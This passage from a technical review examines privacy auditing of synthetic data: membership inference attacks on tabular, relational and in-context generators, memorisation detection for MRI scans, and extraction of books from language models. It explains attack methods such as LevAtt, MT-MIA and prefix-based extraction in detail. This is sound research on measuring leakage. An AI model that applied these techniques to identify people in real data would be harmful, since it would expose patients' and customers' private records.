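4. She calculates the bound from confidence limits on the error rates, using tables that played no part in choosing the attack or its threshold.

*Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) describes a strong adversary who chooses the training set and the differing records. This is appropriate because differential privacy's guarantee covers every possible data set, including the worst.

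The Synth-MIA benchmark trains each generator once per seed and uses the same synthetic table to test membership inference attacks on many people. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) proves that under ε-differential privacy, when a random half of the candidates are in the training set, no attacker can guess a person's membership correctly with probability above 1/(1 + e^−ε), or 73% for ε = 1. A much higher success rate would count against a claim that the generator satisfies differential privacy at that ε. But Synth-MIA scores all its test records from one table, and *Auditing Differential Privacy Guarantees Using Density Estimation* (2024) warns that the scores generally have to be independent to give a valid lower bound on ε.

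A low attack success rate doesn't prove that an algorithm is private. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* constructs an algorithm that isn't differentially private for any finite ε, even though nobody can guess membership with more than 67% accuracy. An attack tested on typical people can miss a record whose membership is completely exposed.

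### PATE-GAN

PATE-GAN is the only generator in the benchmark designed to provide differential privacy. It divides the training records into separate groups and trains a "teacher" on each to distinguish real records from generated ones. The teachers vote on whether each generated record looks real, and the algorithm adds random noise to the vote counts. A "student" learns from the noisy results, and the generator learns to produce records that the student classifies as real. Because each person's record is in only one group, it can change only one teacher's vote, and the noise hides that change. The algorithm tracks the total privacy loss, ε, and stops training when it reaches the limit.

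PATE-GAN had the lowest average AUC in the benchmark, but Ward and colleagues also looked at the ten data sets where attacks on it did best:

| Claimed ε | Best AUC | Members found with no false positives | Members found at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.628 | 19.0% | 29.8% |
| 5 | 0.670 | 24.8% | 32.8% |
| 10 | 0.668 | 25.4% | 32.2% |

They conclude that even a conservative differentially private generator can leak, and remark that nobody would call a hospital table private if an attacker could identify 19% of its patients without error.

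Chance is unlikely to explain the 19%, since the best of ten random scores would find only about 6% even in the smallest data set. But a leak doesn't necessarily violate a differential privacy guarantee. An attack on a generator with ε = 1 can reach an AUC of up to 0.731, well above 0.628, and can identify up to 27.2% of members at a false positive rate of 10%. The reported 29.8% is higher, but choosing the best attack and the worst data sets could easily produce that difference.

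An average over ten data sets can't establish whether the 19% violates the ε = 1 guarantee, because that depends on the number of non-members. If none of 50 non-members causes a false alarm, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 5.8%, and ε = 1 would then allow a true positive rate of up to 15.8%. If none of 1,000 does, the allowed true positive rate would be at most about 0.8%, and 19% would be very strong evidence of a violation.

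Better evidence comes from an audit of the software. Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, examined six public implementations and found 19 privacy violations, with at least one in each. Ward and colleagues used the version in the Python library synthcity, which has three:

- Every teacher ends up seeing all the training data, so one person's record can influence every vote.
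- An indexing error in the accounting routine makes it severely underestimate the ε spent.
- The code reads properties of the data, such as the range of each column, directly from the training records without adding noise.

Ganev and colleagues also tested all six with the kind of experiment the bound requires. In one test, they used real medical records on cervical cancer and a target they had chosen because she was easy to attack. They trained 2,000 generators per implementation, with and without her record, and gave a classifier only simple statistics of each synthetic table, such as the mean and maximum of each column. In the other test, the training set was four identical records of zeros and the target a record of ones. Every implementation promised ε = 1, and in both tests the lower bound was far above 1 for all six. (The number of test runs limited the bound to about 4.7, even for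 a perfect attack.)

The developers had fixed none of the faults by February 2025, seven months before *Synth-MIA* appeared. Its PATE-GAN results are therefore evidence about faulty software, not differential privacy, and the labels ε = 1, 5 and 10 don't describe the tables' actual protection. Despite their results, Ward and colleagues recommend differentially private generators, provided the implementation is correct.

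The low average AUC isn't good evidence of protection either, since it may only reflect the poor quality of PATE-GAN's data. Ganev and colleagues note that when van Breugel and colleagues attacked the same synthcity version of PATE-GAN with DOMIAS, the model leaked more than CTGAN and AdsGAN, which have no differential privacy guarantee.

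## Copying that row-by-row measures miss: digit strings and linked tables

The attacks in the Synth-MIA benchmark treat each person as one row and compare rows column by column. They can miss copying by a language model that writes tables as text, because the model may copy most of a patient's digits but change one that moves the row far from the original. They can also miss copying in a database that spreads each person's data over several tables, when no single row looks copied but the person's records as a whole do.

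### How a language model writes a row

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a single character. To generate tables with it, developers turn each row into a string of column names and values. The probability of a string of tokens w₁, …, w_T is

p(w₁, …, w_T) = Π p(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1}),

so every token depends on the ones before it. Columns have no natural order, and *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) explains that GReaT, a generator of this kind, therefore shuffles them during training. RealTabFormer keeps them in a fixed order and, according to *TabuLa* (2023), encodes numbers digit by digit.

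RealTabFormer generates a platelet count of 199 one digit at a time, predicting a 1, then a 9 given the 1, then another 9 given the 19. If the model has learned a patient's row, the digits it has already written may be enough to single out that row, making the row's next digit the most likely prediction. *When Tables Leak* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that tables encourage this more than prose does, because numbers, unlike sentences, can't be paraphrased.

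Comparing numbers by their digits can give a different result from comparing them by value. For example, 199 and 200 differ by only 1 but have no digits in common, while 4052 and 9052 differ by 5,000 but share three of their four digits.

### Edit distance as an attack score

The Levenshtein or edit distance ℓ(a, b) is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns string a into string b. Ward and colleagues use it in an attack called LevAtt, which writes every record as a string in a consistent format, with separators between the columns. The score of a record x* is

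f(x*) = −min ℓ(x*, s),

where the minimum runs over all synthetic rows s. This is the uncalibrated GAN-Leaks score with edit distance in place of distance between column values.

In the invented example below, the columns are age, creatinine, platelets and hospital bill, with standard deviations of 15, 0.5, 60 and 2,000. The column distance is the Euclidean distance after dividing each column by its standard deviation.

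| | String | Column distance to target | Edit distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 61;1.98;199;4052 | – | – |
| Synthetic row A | 61;1.98;199;9052 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Synthetic row B | 60;2.01;200;3998 | 0.1 | 11 |

Row A needs one substitution, 4 to 9. Row B needs one in the age, three each in creatinine and platelets, and four in the bill. If S held only these two rows, the target's LevAtt score would be −1, because of row A. A distance attack would use row B, and DPI would probably count B among the patient's neighbours and leave out A. But A repeats eleven of her twelve digits, and B is weak evidence of copying if many patients have similar values.

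LevAtt uses no reference set, so, like uncalibrated GAN-Leaks, it gives high scores to records that are easy to imitate. An attacker with a reference set R could correct for this with the calibration used for GAN-Leaks. DPI could also use edit distance to choose its k neighbours. Ward and colleagues point out that formatting can inflate edit distance, since a copied 17.5 is two edits from the original if the generator writes it as 17.500.

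### Tables written from examples in the prompt

A large model can produce a table without further training if its prompt contains real rows and a request for more like them. In this method, called in-context learning, the rows in the prompt serve as the training set T. Ward and colleagues tested Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and TabPFN-V2, which is built for tables. All three date from 2024 or January 2025, so the results may not carry over to current models.

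They used 35 public data sets and gave each model 32, 64 or 128 rows, with three random draws for each size. That makes up to 315 synthetic tables per model, each with as many rows as the model was given. The table gives LevAtt's average results over all of them and over the 20 with the highest AUC.

| Model | AUC, all | AUC, top 20 | Members found with no false positives, all | Same, top 20 | Members found at 10% false positives, all | Same, top 20 |
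|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 0.97 | 8% | 64% | 28% | 93% |
| TabPFN-V2 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 4% | 57% | 19% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0% | 1% | 13% | 27% |

With so few test records, the best 20 of 315 chance results would average about 0.6. GPT-4o-mini's top-20 figure of 0.60 is therefore no evidence of a severe leak on any table, although its overall average of 0.54 does suggest a slight one. Chance cannot explain 0.97. (In his dissertation, Ward gives 0.91 for both Llama and TabPFN-V2, which is still far above chance.)

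The leaks from TabPFN-V2 were highly concentrated in a few tables. If LevAtt found 57% of the members in 20 tables and none in the rest, the average over 315 tables would be 3.6%, close to the 4% reported. An organisation could learn little about its own table from this average.

In the most striking case, TabPFN-V2 received 128 rows of baseball statistics from the Moneyball data set. LevAtt separated all the members from the non-members, while three attacks based on column values failed. Across the experiment, the AUCs of those three attacks were closely correlated with one another and much less correlated with LevAtt's.

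The proposed mechanism does not fit this case well, because TabPFN-V2 does not write digits as text. It samples each column as a number or a category, given the columns it has already sampled. It may have repeated exact numbers from a row but changed a category. With one-hot encoding, one such mismatch can outweigh several matching numbers, while edit distance may change very little. A difference in format between members' and non-members' numbers could also produce perfect separation. Ward and colleagues describe using a consistent precision, which should prevent this, but the number formats are worth checking before anyone treats the Moneyball result as typical.

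### A wider comparison of models that work from a prompt

In *Risk In Context*, Byun, Lin and colleagues (2025) had already tested these three models on the same 35 data sets with attacks on column values. They compared the models with generators, including TabDiff, trained on the same small samples. They also tested SMOTE, an older method that places each synthetic record between two similar real ones. For each synthetic table, they kept the result of the strongest of 13 attacks.

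| Generator | Best AUC | Members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | 0.831 | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.667 | 18.1% |
| TVAE | 0.627 | 6.1% |
| TabPFN-V2 | 0.620 | 6.0% |
| TabDiff | 0.600 | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.587 | 5.4% |
| CTGAN | 0.580 | 4.2% |

Byun and colleagues conclude that the models that work from a prompt are at the upper end of the risk range. Their figures support this for Llama but not for GPT-4o-mini, which had a lower AUC than two of the three trained neural generators. Part of every figure is also due to keeping the best of 13 attacks. If each test used as many non-members as members, the best of 13 independent random scores would average about 0.59, so GPT-4o-mini and CTGAN show little or no leakage here. (The real attacks overlap, which makes the true baseline somewhat lower.)

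The same correction affects their finding that smaller samples leak more. GPT-4o-mini's AUC fell from 0.617 with 32 rows to 0.563 with 128, but the chance level would also fall, from 0.62 to 0.56. LevAtt gives better evidence of a size effect because it is a single attack, so selection does not inflate its average. For Llama, LevAtt's AUC fell from 0.67 with 32 rows to 0.60 with 128.

LevAtt did not always beat the column-based attacks, so an auditor would want to run both kinds. For Llama, it found 8% of members with no false positives, while the best of the 13 column-based attacks found 10%. For TabPFN-V2, it found 4%, compared with 1.5%.

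Byun and colleagues also varied the prompt for Llama on the four data sets with the most leakage, where the default AUC was 0.814. Working in batches of ten rows reduced it to 0.702. Leaving summary statistics out of the prompt raised it to 0.878, and lowering the temperature, which makes the model's output less random, hardly changed it. They recommend small batches, a low temperature and summary statistics, and report that this preserves over 90% of the data's quality. But with small batches, the score for how well the synthetic table preserved correlations between columns fell from 0.232 to 0.036, which would make the table of little use to a medical researcher.

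The smaller batches seem to help mainly by removing unusual people from the output. Among records with rare values, the AUC fell from 0.979 to 0.740, and Llama's synthetic values clustered around the middle of each column. This reduces the kind of leak that exposed the "Holland-Netherlands" record, but it also leaves such patients out of the data.

### Fine-tuned models

With more data, a developer can fine-tune a language model, meaning continue its training on the table itself. Ward and colleagues ran LevAtt on ten generators and five data sets, with synthetic tables as large as the training sets. RealTabFormer leaked the most:

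| Data set | AUC | Members found at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structure (CASP) | 0.70 | 35% |
| Steel plate faults | 0.69 | 33% |
| Diabetes | 0.67 | 25% |
| Californian housing | 0.62 | 17% |
| Abalone | 0.59 | 17% |

The other language models without differential privacy averaged between 0.53 and 0.56. CTGAN and TVAE, which do not write text, averaged 0.49 and 0.50. These two serve as controls, and their scores suggest that LevAtt does not separate members from non-members when there is no string copying to find.

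The result for RealTabFormer looks surprising because its designers took steps against copying. *REaLTabFormer* (Solatorio and Dupriez, 2023) describes a statistic for detecting overfitting during training and a technique called target masking, which hides some of the values the model would otherwise learn to reproduce. But Ward and colleagues ran the model with a masking rate of zero. Their experiment is evidence against the model as they configured it, and doesn't show how much masking would help.

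They also conclude from the prompt experiment that leakage grows with model size. The evidence for this is weak, because the experiment compared three models of different designs, two of them of undisclosed size, and the fine-tuned models showed the opposite trend. RealTabFormer's average AUC was 0.65 with GPT-2, a small model, and fell to 0.53 when Ward and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with Mistral, which has seven billion parameters. They suspect that the settings suited GPT-2 better, since the larger models also produced worse data.

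Two other experiments used RealTabFormer alone. LevAtt's AUC rose steadily as the synthetic table grew from a quarter of the size of the training set to ten times its size. On the steel data, it rose by about 20 percentage points between one and ten times. A model that generates more rows has more chances to repeat a memorised one. Synth-MIA had found that size had little effect, but it only tested synthetic tables up to three times the size of the training set.

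In the other experiment, the researchers simulated records with ten-digit numbers and added columns one at a time. The AUC rose until each row held about 100 digits, then levelled off. They interpret the rise as a sign that models memorise longer strings more. It could also mean that the attack became more sensitive, because two unrelated rows are less likely to look alike by chance when they have more digits.

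### Two defences and what they cost

Ward and colleagues tested two ways of disrupting copied digits. Their Digit Modifier works on the finished table. It changes each digit of a value x with probability

p_min + (p_max − p_min) · |x| / M,

where M is the largest absolute value in the column. With p_min = 5% and p_max = 20%, each digit in a value half as large as M has a 12.5% chance of changing.

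The method treats the first digit of a number like the last, which badly damages the data. In one test, the simulated values clustered closely around 300, so changing 301 to 401 produced a number far outside the real range. As the researchers changed more digits, LevAtt's AUC fell from above 0.83, but the distance between the synthetic and real distributions rose sharply.

The alternative, the Tendency-based Logit Processor, acts while the model is writing. Before choosing a token, a language model gives each candidate a score called a logit, and a candidate's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. The processor scales the logits to run from 0 to 1, raises them to the power 1/t, and scales them back to their original range. Suppose three candidates have logits of 10, 8 and 0, and t = 2. The scaled values 1, 0.8 and 0 become 1, 0.894 and 0, and the final logits are 10, 8.94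 and 0. The first candidate was 7.4 times as likely as the second and is now 2.9 times as likely. The memorised digit is still the most likely, but the model more often writes another plausible one.

On the simulated and protein data, this reduced LevAtt's AUC from as much as 0.79 to about 0.55. The share of members it found at a 10% false positive rate fell from 48% to under 12.5%. One measure of the distance between the synthetic and real distributions hardly changed, but models trained on the protected protein data made larger errors on real records than models trained on the unprotected synthetic data.

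The privacy result is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers kept increasing t until LevAtt's performance fell below their target. They did not test an attacker who knew about the defence, and they acknowledge that neither method gives a formal guarantee.

Ward and colleagues also tested DP2Stage, which fine-tunes GPT-2 with differential privacy. With ε = 10, LevAtt's average AUC was 0.50, but classifiers trained on the synthetic data also averaged 0.50 on real records, which is no better than guessing. This is little evidence for differential privacy in particular, since a table of random numbers would score the same on both tests. They add that differential privacy is incompatible with in-context learning because there is no training step to protect. That claim is too strong, because a developer can add noise while the model generates from the prompt, and Byun and colleagues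 cite a method that makes generation from examples differentially private.

### When one person has many rows

A hospital usually stores its data in a relational database, a set of tables linked by identifiers. Each patient has one row in a parent table, and each admission has one row in a child table. The child table has a column, called a foreign key, that holds the patient's identifier. A patient might have one admission or forty.

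Generators reproduce these links in different ways. RealTabFormer generates the parent table first, then the child rows for each parent. ClavaDDPM groups similar parents and uses the groups to guide how it generates the child table. RelDiff (Hudovernik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) generates the network of links first, then fills in all the tables together.

The way RelDiff generates links also carries a risk. To keep the database realistic, it preserves the exact number of rows in each table and links for each row. If one real patient had 87 admissions, one synthetic patient will too, whatever the other columns contain. An insurer who knew an applicant had been admitted 87 times could look for that number, much as an attacker could look for a rare country of birth. Comparing individual rows would not reveal the match.

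Ward, Wang and Cheng (2026), in *Finding Connections*, propose testing whether a whole person was in the training data. They represent the database as a graph in which each row is a node, each foreign key is an edge, and each node's type is its table. A person is a connected subgraph, such as a patient's row with all her admissions. If no person appears in both the training and holdout data, identifying one of a person's rows as a training member means that all of that person's rows are members.

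Their attack, MT-MIA, works as follows:

1. The attacker trains a graph neural network on the synthetic database alone. The network passes information along the edges and compresses each synthetic person into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. Training rewards embeddings from which a second network can reconstruct the person's parent row and the sum of the linked rows' values.
3. The attacker uses the trained network to compute an embedding for the target person.
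4. The score is minus the distance from that embedding to the nearest synthetic person's embedding.

The attack therefore still uses the distance to the closest record, but each "record" is now a summary of all the rows for one person.

To motivate MT-MIA, Ward and colleagues simulated customers with random attributes, giving members 100 transactions each and non-members one. Attacks on single rows could do no better than guessing, while MT-MIA reached an AUC of 0.999. This shows that the number of linked rows can carry information, but the simulation isn't a fair test of membership inference because the members and non-members come from different populations. Even a generator that modelled the members' population perfectly and copied nobody would fail the test.

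### Results on three real databases

The main experiment avoids this problem by drawing members and non-members from the same databases. Each training set held 1,000 Californian households, airline customers or Airbnb users, with linked rows for the people in each household, the customers' flight activity or the users' browsing sessions. Including the linked rows, the sets had between 3,808 and 24,552 records. The comparison attacks used only the parent row, and the table gives the best of three such attacks for each measure.

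| Generator and data | AUC: parent row | AUC: MT-MIA | No false positives: parent row | No false positives: MT-MIA | 1% false positives: parent row | 1% false positives: MT-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClavaDDPM, California | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0% | 7% | 11% | 15% |
| ClavaDDPM, Airbnb | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0% | 1% | 6% | 9% |
| ClavaDDPM, airline | 0.69 | 0.66 | 7% | 17% | 12% | 31% |
| RelDiff, California | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0% | 15% | 13% | 22% |
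| RelDiff, Airbnb | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0% | 3% | 2% | 6% |
| RelDiff, airline | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| RealTabFormer, California | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| RealTabFormer, Airbnb | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| RealTabFormer, airline | 0.54 | 0.51 | 1% | 1% | 5% | 3% |

MT-MIA had a lower AUC than the parent-row attacks in six of the nine cases, but it did better at low false positive rates. It identified 15% of the Californian households in RelDiff's training data without any false positives, compared with about 0.1% by chance. Some of the other results are less stable. For example, the 7% for ClavaDDPM on the same data is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points.

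It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the graph network, because the parent-row attacks had no information about the linked rows. A simpler attacker could add columns to the parent table for the number of linked rows and their average values, then use an ordinary distance attack. Ward and colleagues describe this option but did not test it on the real databases. They object that the attacker would have to guess which summaries matter. In the MIDST contest, which also included ClavaDDPM's linked tables, the winner ignored every table but the main one, and entrants who tried to use the links often did worse.

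Attacks on parts of the embedding showed that ClavaDDPM leaked from different places in different databases. In its most exposed run on the Californian data, the part that summarises the linked people found 18% of households with no false positives, while the part for the household's own row found none. On the airline data, the part for the customer's own row found 36% and the part for flight activity almost none. (The network has already mixed some information from linked rows into the first part, so the two are not fully separate.)

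Auditing only the child rows can also mislead. A distance attack on ClavaDDPM's child tables had an AUC of 0.51 for both Airbnb sessions and airline activity, which would normally look safe. For the people behind those rows, MT-MIA's AUC was 0.79 on the Airbnb data and 0.66 on the airline data. A browsing session that resembles nothing in the synthetic data is still exposed if an attacker can identify its user.

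### Choosing what to measure

RealTabFormer had the highest average AUC in the Synth-MIA benchmark and leaked more than the other fine-tuned models under LevAtt. It leaked least under MT-MIA, probably because it reproduced the links between tables poorly. On the airline data, it scored 0.06 out of 1 for matching the number of linked rows per customer, so it left few patterns of linked rows for the attack to detect. MT-MIA does not look for copied strings, so the low result is not evidence that the model's digits are safe.

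A low DPI has similar limits. If no training patient has an unusual number of synthetic neighbours, the generator has probably not concentrated its output around their rows under the chosen distance, but it may still have copied a single rare value, most of the digits in a row, or one patient's pattern of admissions. An auditor should therefore decide whether she is protecting a value, a row or a person, and choose a representation in which copying that unit brings records closer together. With a reference database, she could also compute DPI for whole people by counting synthetic and reference people among the nearest embeddings.

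It is not always obvious where one person's records end. In the Californian data the unit was a household, so one successful guess exposed everyone in it. In a hospital database, patients who share a doctor are connected through the doctor's row, so the auditor has to decide which links to cut.

Differential privacy also depends on whether the protected unit is a row or a patient. If a generator satisfies ε-differential privacy for single rows, a patient with 20 rows has only the weaker guarantee of 20ε. An ε of 0.5 per row becomes 10 for that patient.

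## Measuring copies of images and text

An auditor can compare two table rows column by column, but images are harder to compare. Rotating a brain scan by three degrees changes nearly every pixel but not the anatomy it shows. Researchers therefore usually pass images through a neural network and compare the lists of numbers it outputs, called features. Text is easier to compare directly, token by token. A language model also assigns a probability to any passage, so researchers can calculate how often it would reproduce the passage without repeatedly sampling text from the model.

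### A Memorization Index for MRI scans

Deo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage*, score one slice of an MRI scan at a time. Their features come from MRI-CORE, a network already trained on many kinds of MRI scan. The method has five steps:

1. Take features of the test slice and of every training slice from three layers of MRI-CORE. The early layer (3) responds to fine texture, the late one (11) to overall anatomy, and layer 7 lies between them.
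2. Whiten the features in each layer, which means rescaling them so that they have equal variance and no correlation across the training set. Otherwise a few highly variable features would dominate the comparison.
3. In each layer, find the training slice most similar to the test slice. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical features and about 0 for unrelated ones.
4. Combine the three highest similarities into their geometric mean, s = (s₃ · s₇ · s₁₁)^(1/3).
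5. Compare s with a baseline. Ten times over, draw two random halves of the training set and match the slices in one half against the other. If these similarities have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the two scores are

MI = (s − μ)/σ and ONI = −tanh(MI).

MI is the Memorization Index. The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so the Overfit/Novelty Index (ONI) is near −1 for a slice that is likely a copy, 0 for one of typical similarity, and near +1 for a novel one.

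Suppose μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.1. A slice with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 has s ≈ 0.80, so its MI is about 2 and its ONI about −0.96. If the last similarity were 0.1, s would drop to 0.42 and the ONI would rise to +0.95. A slice therefore has to resemble a training slice at all three scales to count as a copy.

A perfect generator ought to score about 0 on this scale, but real slices from outside the training set had an average ONI of 0.70 to 0.74. The baseline may explain this. If Deo and colleagues drew the two halves independently, about half of the slices in one would also be in the other and match themselves with a similarity of 1. If the rest had a typical similarity of s₀, the baseline would have a mean of (1 + s₀)/2 and a standard deviation of (1 − s₀)/2. An unseen slice would then have an MI of −1 and an ONI of 0.76, close to the observed values, and even an exact copy would only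 reach −0.76. Whatever the cause, an auditor should compare a generator's output with the scores of real holdout slices rather than with zero.

### The test with planted duplicates

To validate the index, the researchers took 500 random slices from each of three data sets, covering the brain, the spine, and the knee and thigh. They split each set of 500 into training and test slices, then replaced 5%, 15%, 30% or 45% of the test slices with copies of training slices. They altered these copies in various ways and checked whether the index ranked the altered copies above the genuine test slices.

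| Change to the planted copy | Mean AUC | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Added noise (stronger level) | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Brighter or darker | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Rotation by 3° | 0.871 | 0.805 |
| Rotation by 5° | 0.758 | 0.711 |
| Horizontal flip | 0.733 | 0.626 |
| Vertical flip | 0.727 | 0.635 |

The index was almost perfect when the copy stayed in place but much weaker when it moved. Deo and colleagues suggest averaging the features over several rotations and shifts to correct this.

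The average index rose almost linearly with the share of duplicates. The image-quality score FID also improved, so a developer who relied on FID alone could mistake copying for a better model.

The researchers also report that their score varied 6 to 20 times less between types of alteration than C_T, the score from the 2020 three-sample test. That comparison is hard to interpret because C_T, an average of z-scores, has no upper limit, and a score confined to a narrow range will vary less even if it is no more reliable.

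Planted duplicates are useful because the right answer is known. They show that the index can find a training slice placed in the test set, and roughly how much the slice can be altered before the index misses it. Deo and colleagues did not score any generated scans, and planted duplicates are weaker evidence about the near-copies a generator produces, which could keep one patient's unusual anatomy while changing the texture, bend the whole brain slightly, or blend two patients.

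Whitening could make such near-copies particularly hard to find. Each data set had fewer than 500 training slices, but a network of this type produces 768 features per layer. With more features than slices, full whitening makes all training slices about equally different from one another, even if two show very similar anatomy. The index would still detect exact copies, but it would barely distinguish near-copies from other images.

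### Training a network to recognise copies

Another approach is to train the network to ignore certain changes to a scan, such as flips and rotations. Dar et al. (2023), in *Investigating Data Memorization in 3D Latent Diffusion Models for Medical Image Synthesis*, did this with contrastive learning, which makes a scan's features similar to those of its altered versions and different from those of other scans. A generated scan counts as a potential copy if its features are close enough to those of a real scan.

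*Memorization Detection Benchmark for Generative Image models* (2024) compared many combinations of network, training method and distance on medical images. Contrastive networks trained with a triplet loss were best at detecting altered copies. For a scan a, an altered copy p and a different scan n, this loss is

max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m),

so it reaches zero only when the copy is closer than the other scan by at least a margin m. Three quite different networks (DINOv2, DenseNet121 and ResNet50) all did well with it. The best distances were Bray–Curtis, which divides the sum of the differences between two feature lists by the sum of their totals, and standardised Euclidean distance, which divides each feature by its standard deviation. The second resembles whitening but leaves correlations between features alone, so it avoids the problem of having too few slices.

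These results suggest a way to make the index handle flips and rotations better. But the benchmark also tested altered copies of training images, and a network trained to ignore flips may do well on flips but not on the changes a generator makes.

Scardace, Puglisi and colleagues (2025) tested methods for detecting copies in generated brain scans in *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models*. To encourage copying, they trained a diffusion model on up to 15 copies of each brain slice, with a caption unique to each. Three experts labelled 13,170 pairs of real and generated slices as duplicate, similar or different. The contrastive method of Dar et al., which the researchers had to rebuild from its description, found only 1.8% of the duplicates. A method based on a general biomedical network found none. A third method found them all, but 71% of the pairs it flagged were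 not duplicates.

The new detector, DeepSSIM, found 92% of the duplicates, and 89% of the matches it flagged were correct. It is a network trained to predict SSIM, a standard pixel-based measure of structural similarity, without aligning the two images. SSIM found nearly every duplicate when the images were aligned but only 1.5% after random flips, rotations and contrast changes, while DeepSSIM's results barely changed.

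The comparison probably overstates DeepSSIM's advantage. On aligned images, SSIM matched the experts' labels with an average F1 score of 99.98% across all three categories. People judging whether two brains are "similar" or "different" would rarely agree that closely with any formula, so the labels may not be independent of SSIM. The earlier detectors also used preset thresholds. Better thresholds might have helped, although the detectors' scores separated the three categories poorly at any threshold. The experiment is still a good reason not to assume that a detector validated on planted copies will work on generated ones.

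*SolidMark* adds a pattern, or key, to each image before training, then tests whether the trained generator can fill in the key when given the rest of the image. If the keys are random, the generator can't predict them from general patterns in the data, so correct keys are evidence of memorisation. The developer has to add the keys before training, so the method can't be used to audit a generator that has already been released.

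### Extracting training images

Extraction means recovering training data from a model's output. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 2023 attack on diffusion models, researchers generated 175 million images and found 50 that the model had memorised.

The 2025 paper extracted 698 images from VAR-d30 with only 5,000 generations. VAR-d30 is an autoregressive model, which turns a picture into tokens and predicts later tokens from earlier ones, much as a language model does. The researchers worked in three steps:

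1. They fed every ImageNet training picture into the model and measured how well it predicted the picture's tokens. They kept the five best-predicted pictures in each of 1,000 classes.
2. They gave the model the first tokens of each candidate and let it complete the rest.
3. They compared the result with the original using SSCD, a network built to detect copied images, and counted a similarity of at least 0.75 as extraction.

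The same procedure produced no matches for pictures outside the training set. But the two counts, 698 from 5,000 and 50 from 175 million, are not comparable as measures of how much the models leak. The 2025 attack started with the training pictures and gave the model part of each one, so it resembles an audit by the model's owner more than theft by an outsider. The 2023 attack used only captions or class labels.

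### Extraction rates for text

Researchers measure extraction from language models in a similar way. They split a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, prompt the model with the prefix, and check whether it produces the suffix. The extraction rate is

number of passages completed successfully / number of passages tried.

The simplest version uses greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses its most probable next token, so each passage either succeeds or fails on a single attempt. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replace this yes-or-no result with the probability p that the model produces the suffix when it samples its tokens at random. They calculate p from the token probabilities, without drawing samples.

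In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this to 200 books and 14 models. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and used the first 50 tokens as the prefix and the last 50 as the suffix. They counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because a 50-token suffix reaches it only if the model gives each correct token a probability of about 87% on average.

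They measure copying of a whole book by coverage, the share of the book's characters that lie in at least one extracted suffix. The table shows coverage at three stricter thresholds for models trained on a collection that includes both books.

| Model and book | p ≥ 1% | p ≥ 10% | p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
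| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

For most books and models, the researchers could extract almost nothing. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, reproduced only about 0.6% of random passages from the whole collection, yet it had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter* and *1984*. The 200 books aren't a representative sample of the collection, because the researchers picked half of them deliberately, including many popular titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

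### How the prompt, the matching rule and repeated attempts change the rate

A longer prefix usually raises the rate. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* by Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. But a longer prefix requires the attacker to already have more of the book. Cooper and colleagues started the model with just "Mr. and Mrs. D" and fed its output back as the next prompt. By searching for the most probable continuation and inserting the chapter headings, they recovered nearly all of *Harry Potter*, with a similarity of 0.992 to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

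*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same group, varied the matching rule and the decoding method. It tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in that data. An exact match required all 50 tokens to be correct, while the looser rule allowed an edit distance of up to five tokens. The attack on table rows counted edit distance in characters instead.

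| | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy completion | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% per random attempt | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The reported copying rate for the same model and passages can differ by a factor of four. Exact matching misses copies with trivial changes. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, a Llama 2 model had a 78% probability of reproducing the text with only an extra space after a dash.

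The lower row counts passages that might take many attempts to obtain. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.1%, that is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after about 3,000. Someone who prompts the model once faces a much smaller risk than the 2.57% suggests, while a service with millions of users may produce the passage regularly. (The 2.57% is also a lower bound, because the search for near matches does not find them all.)

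### The baseline for text

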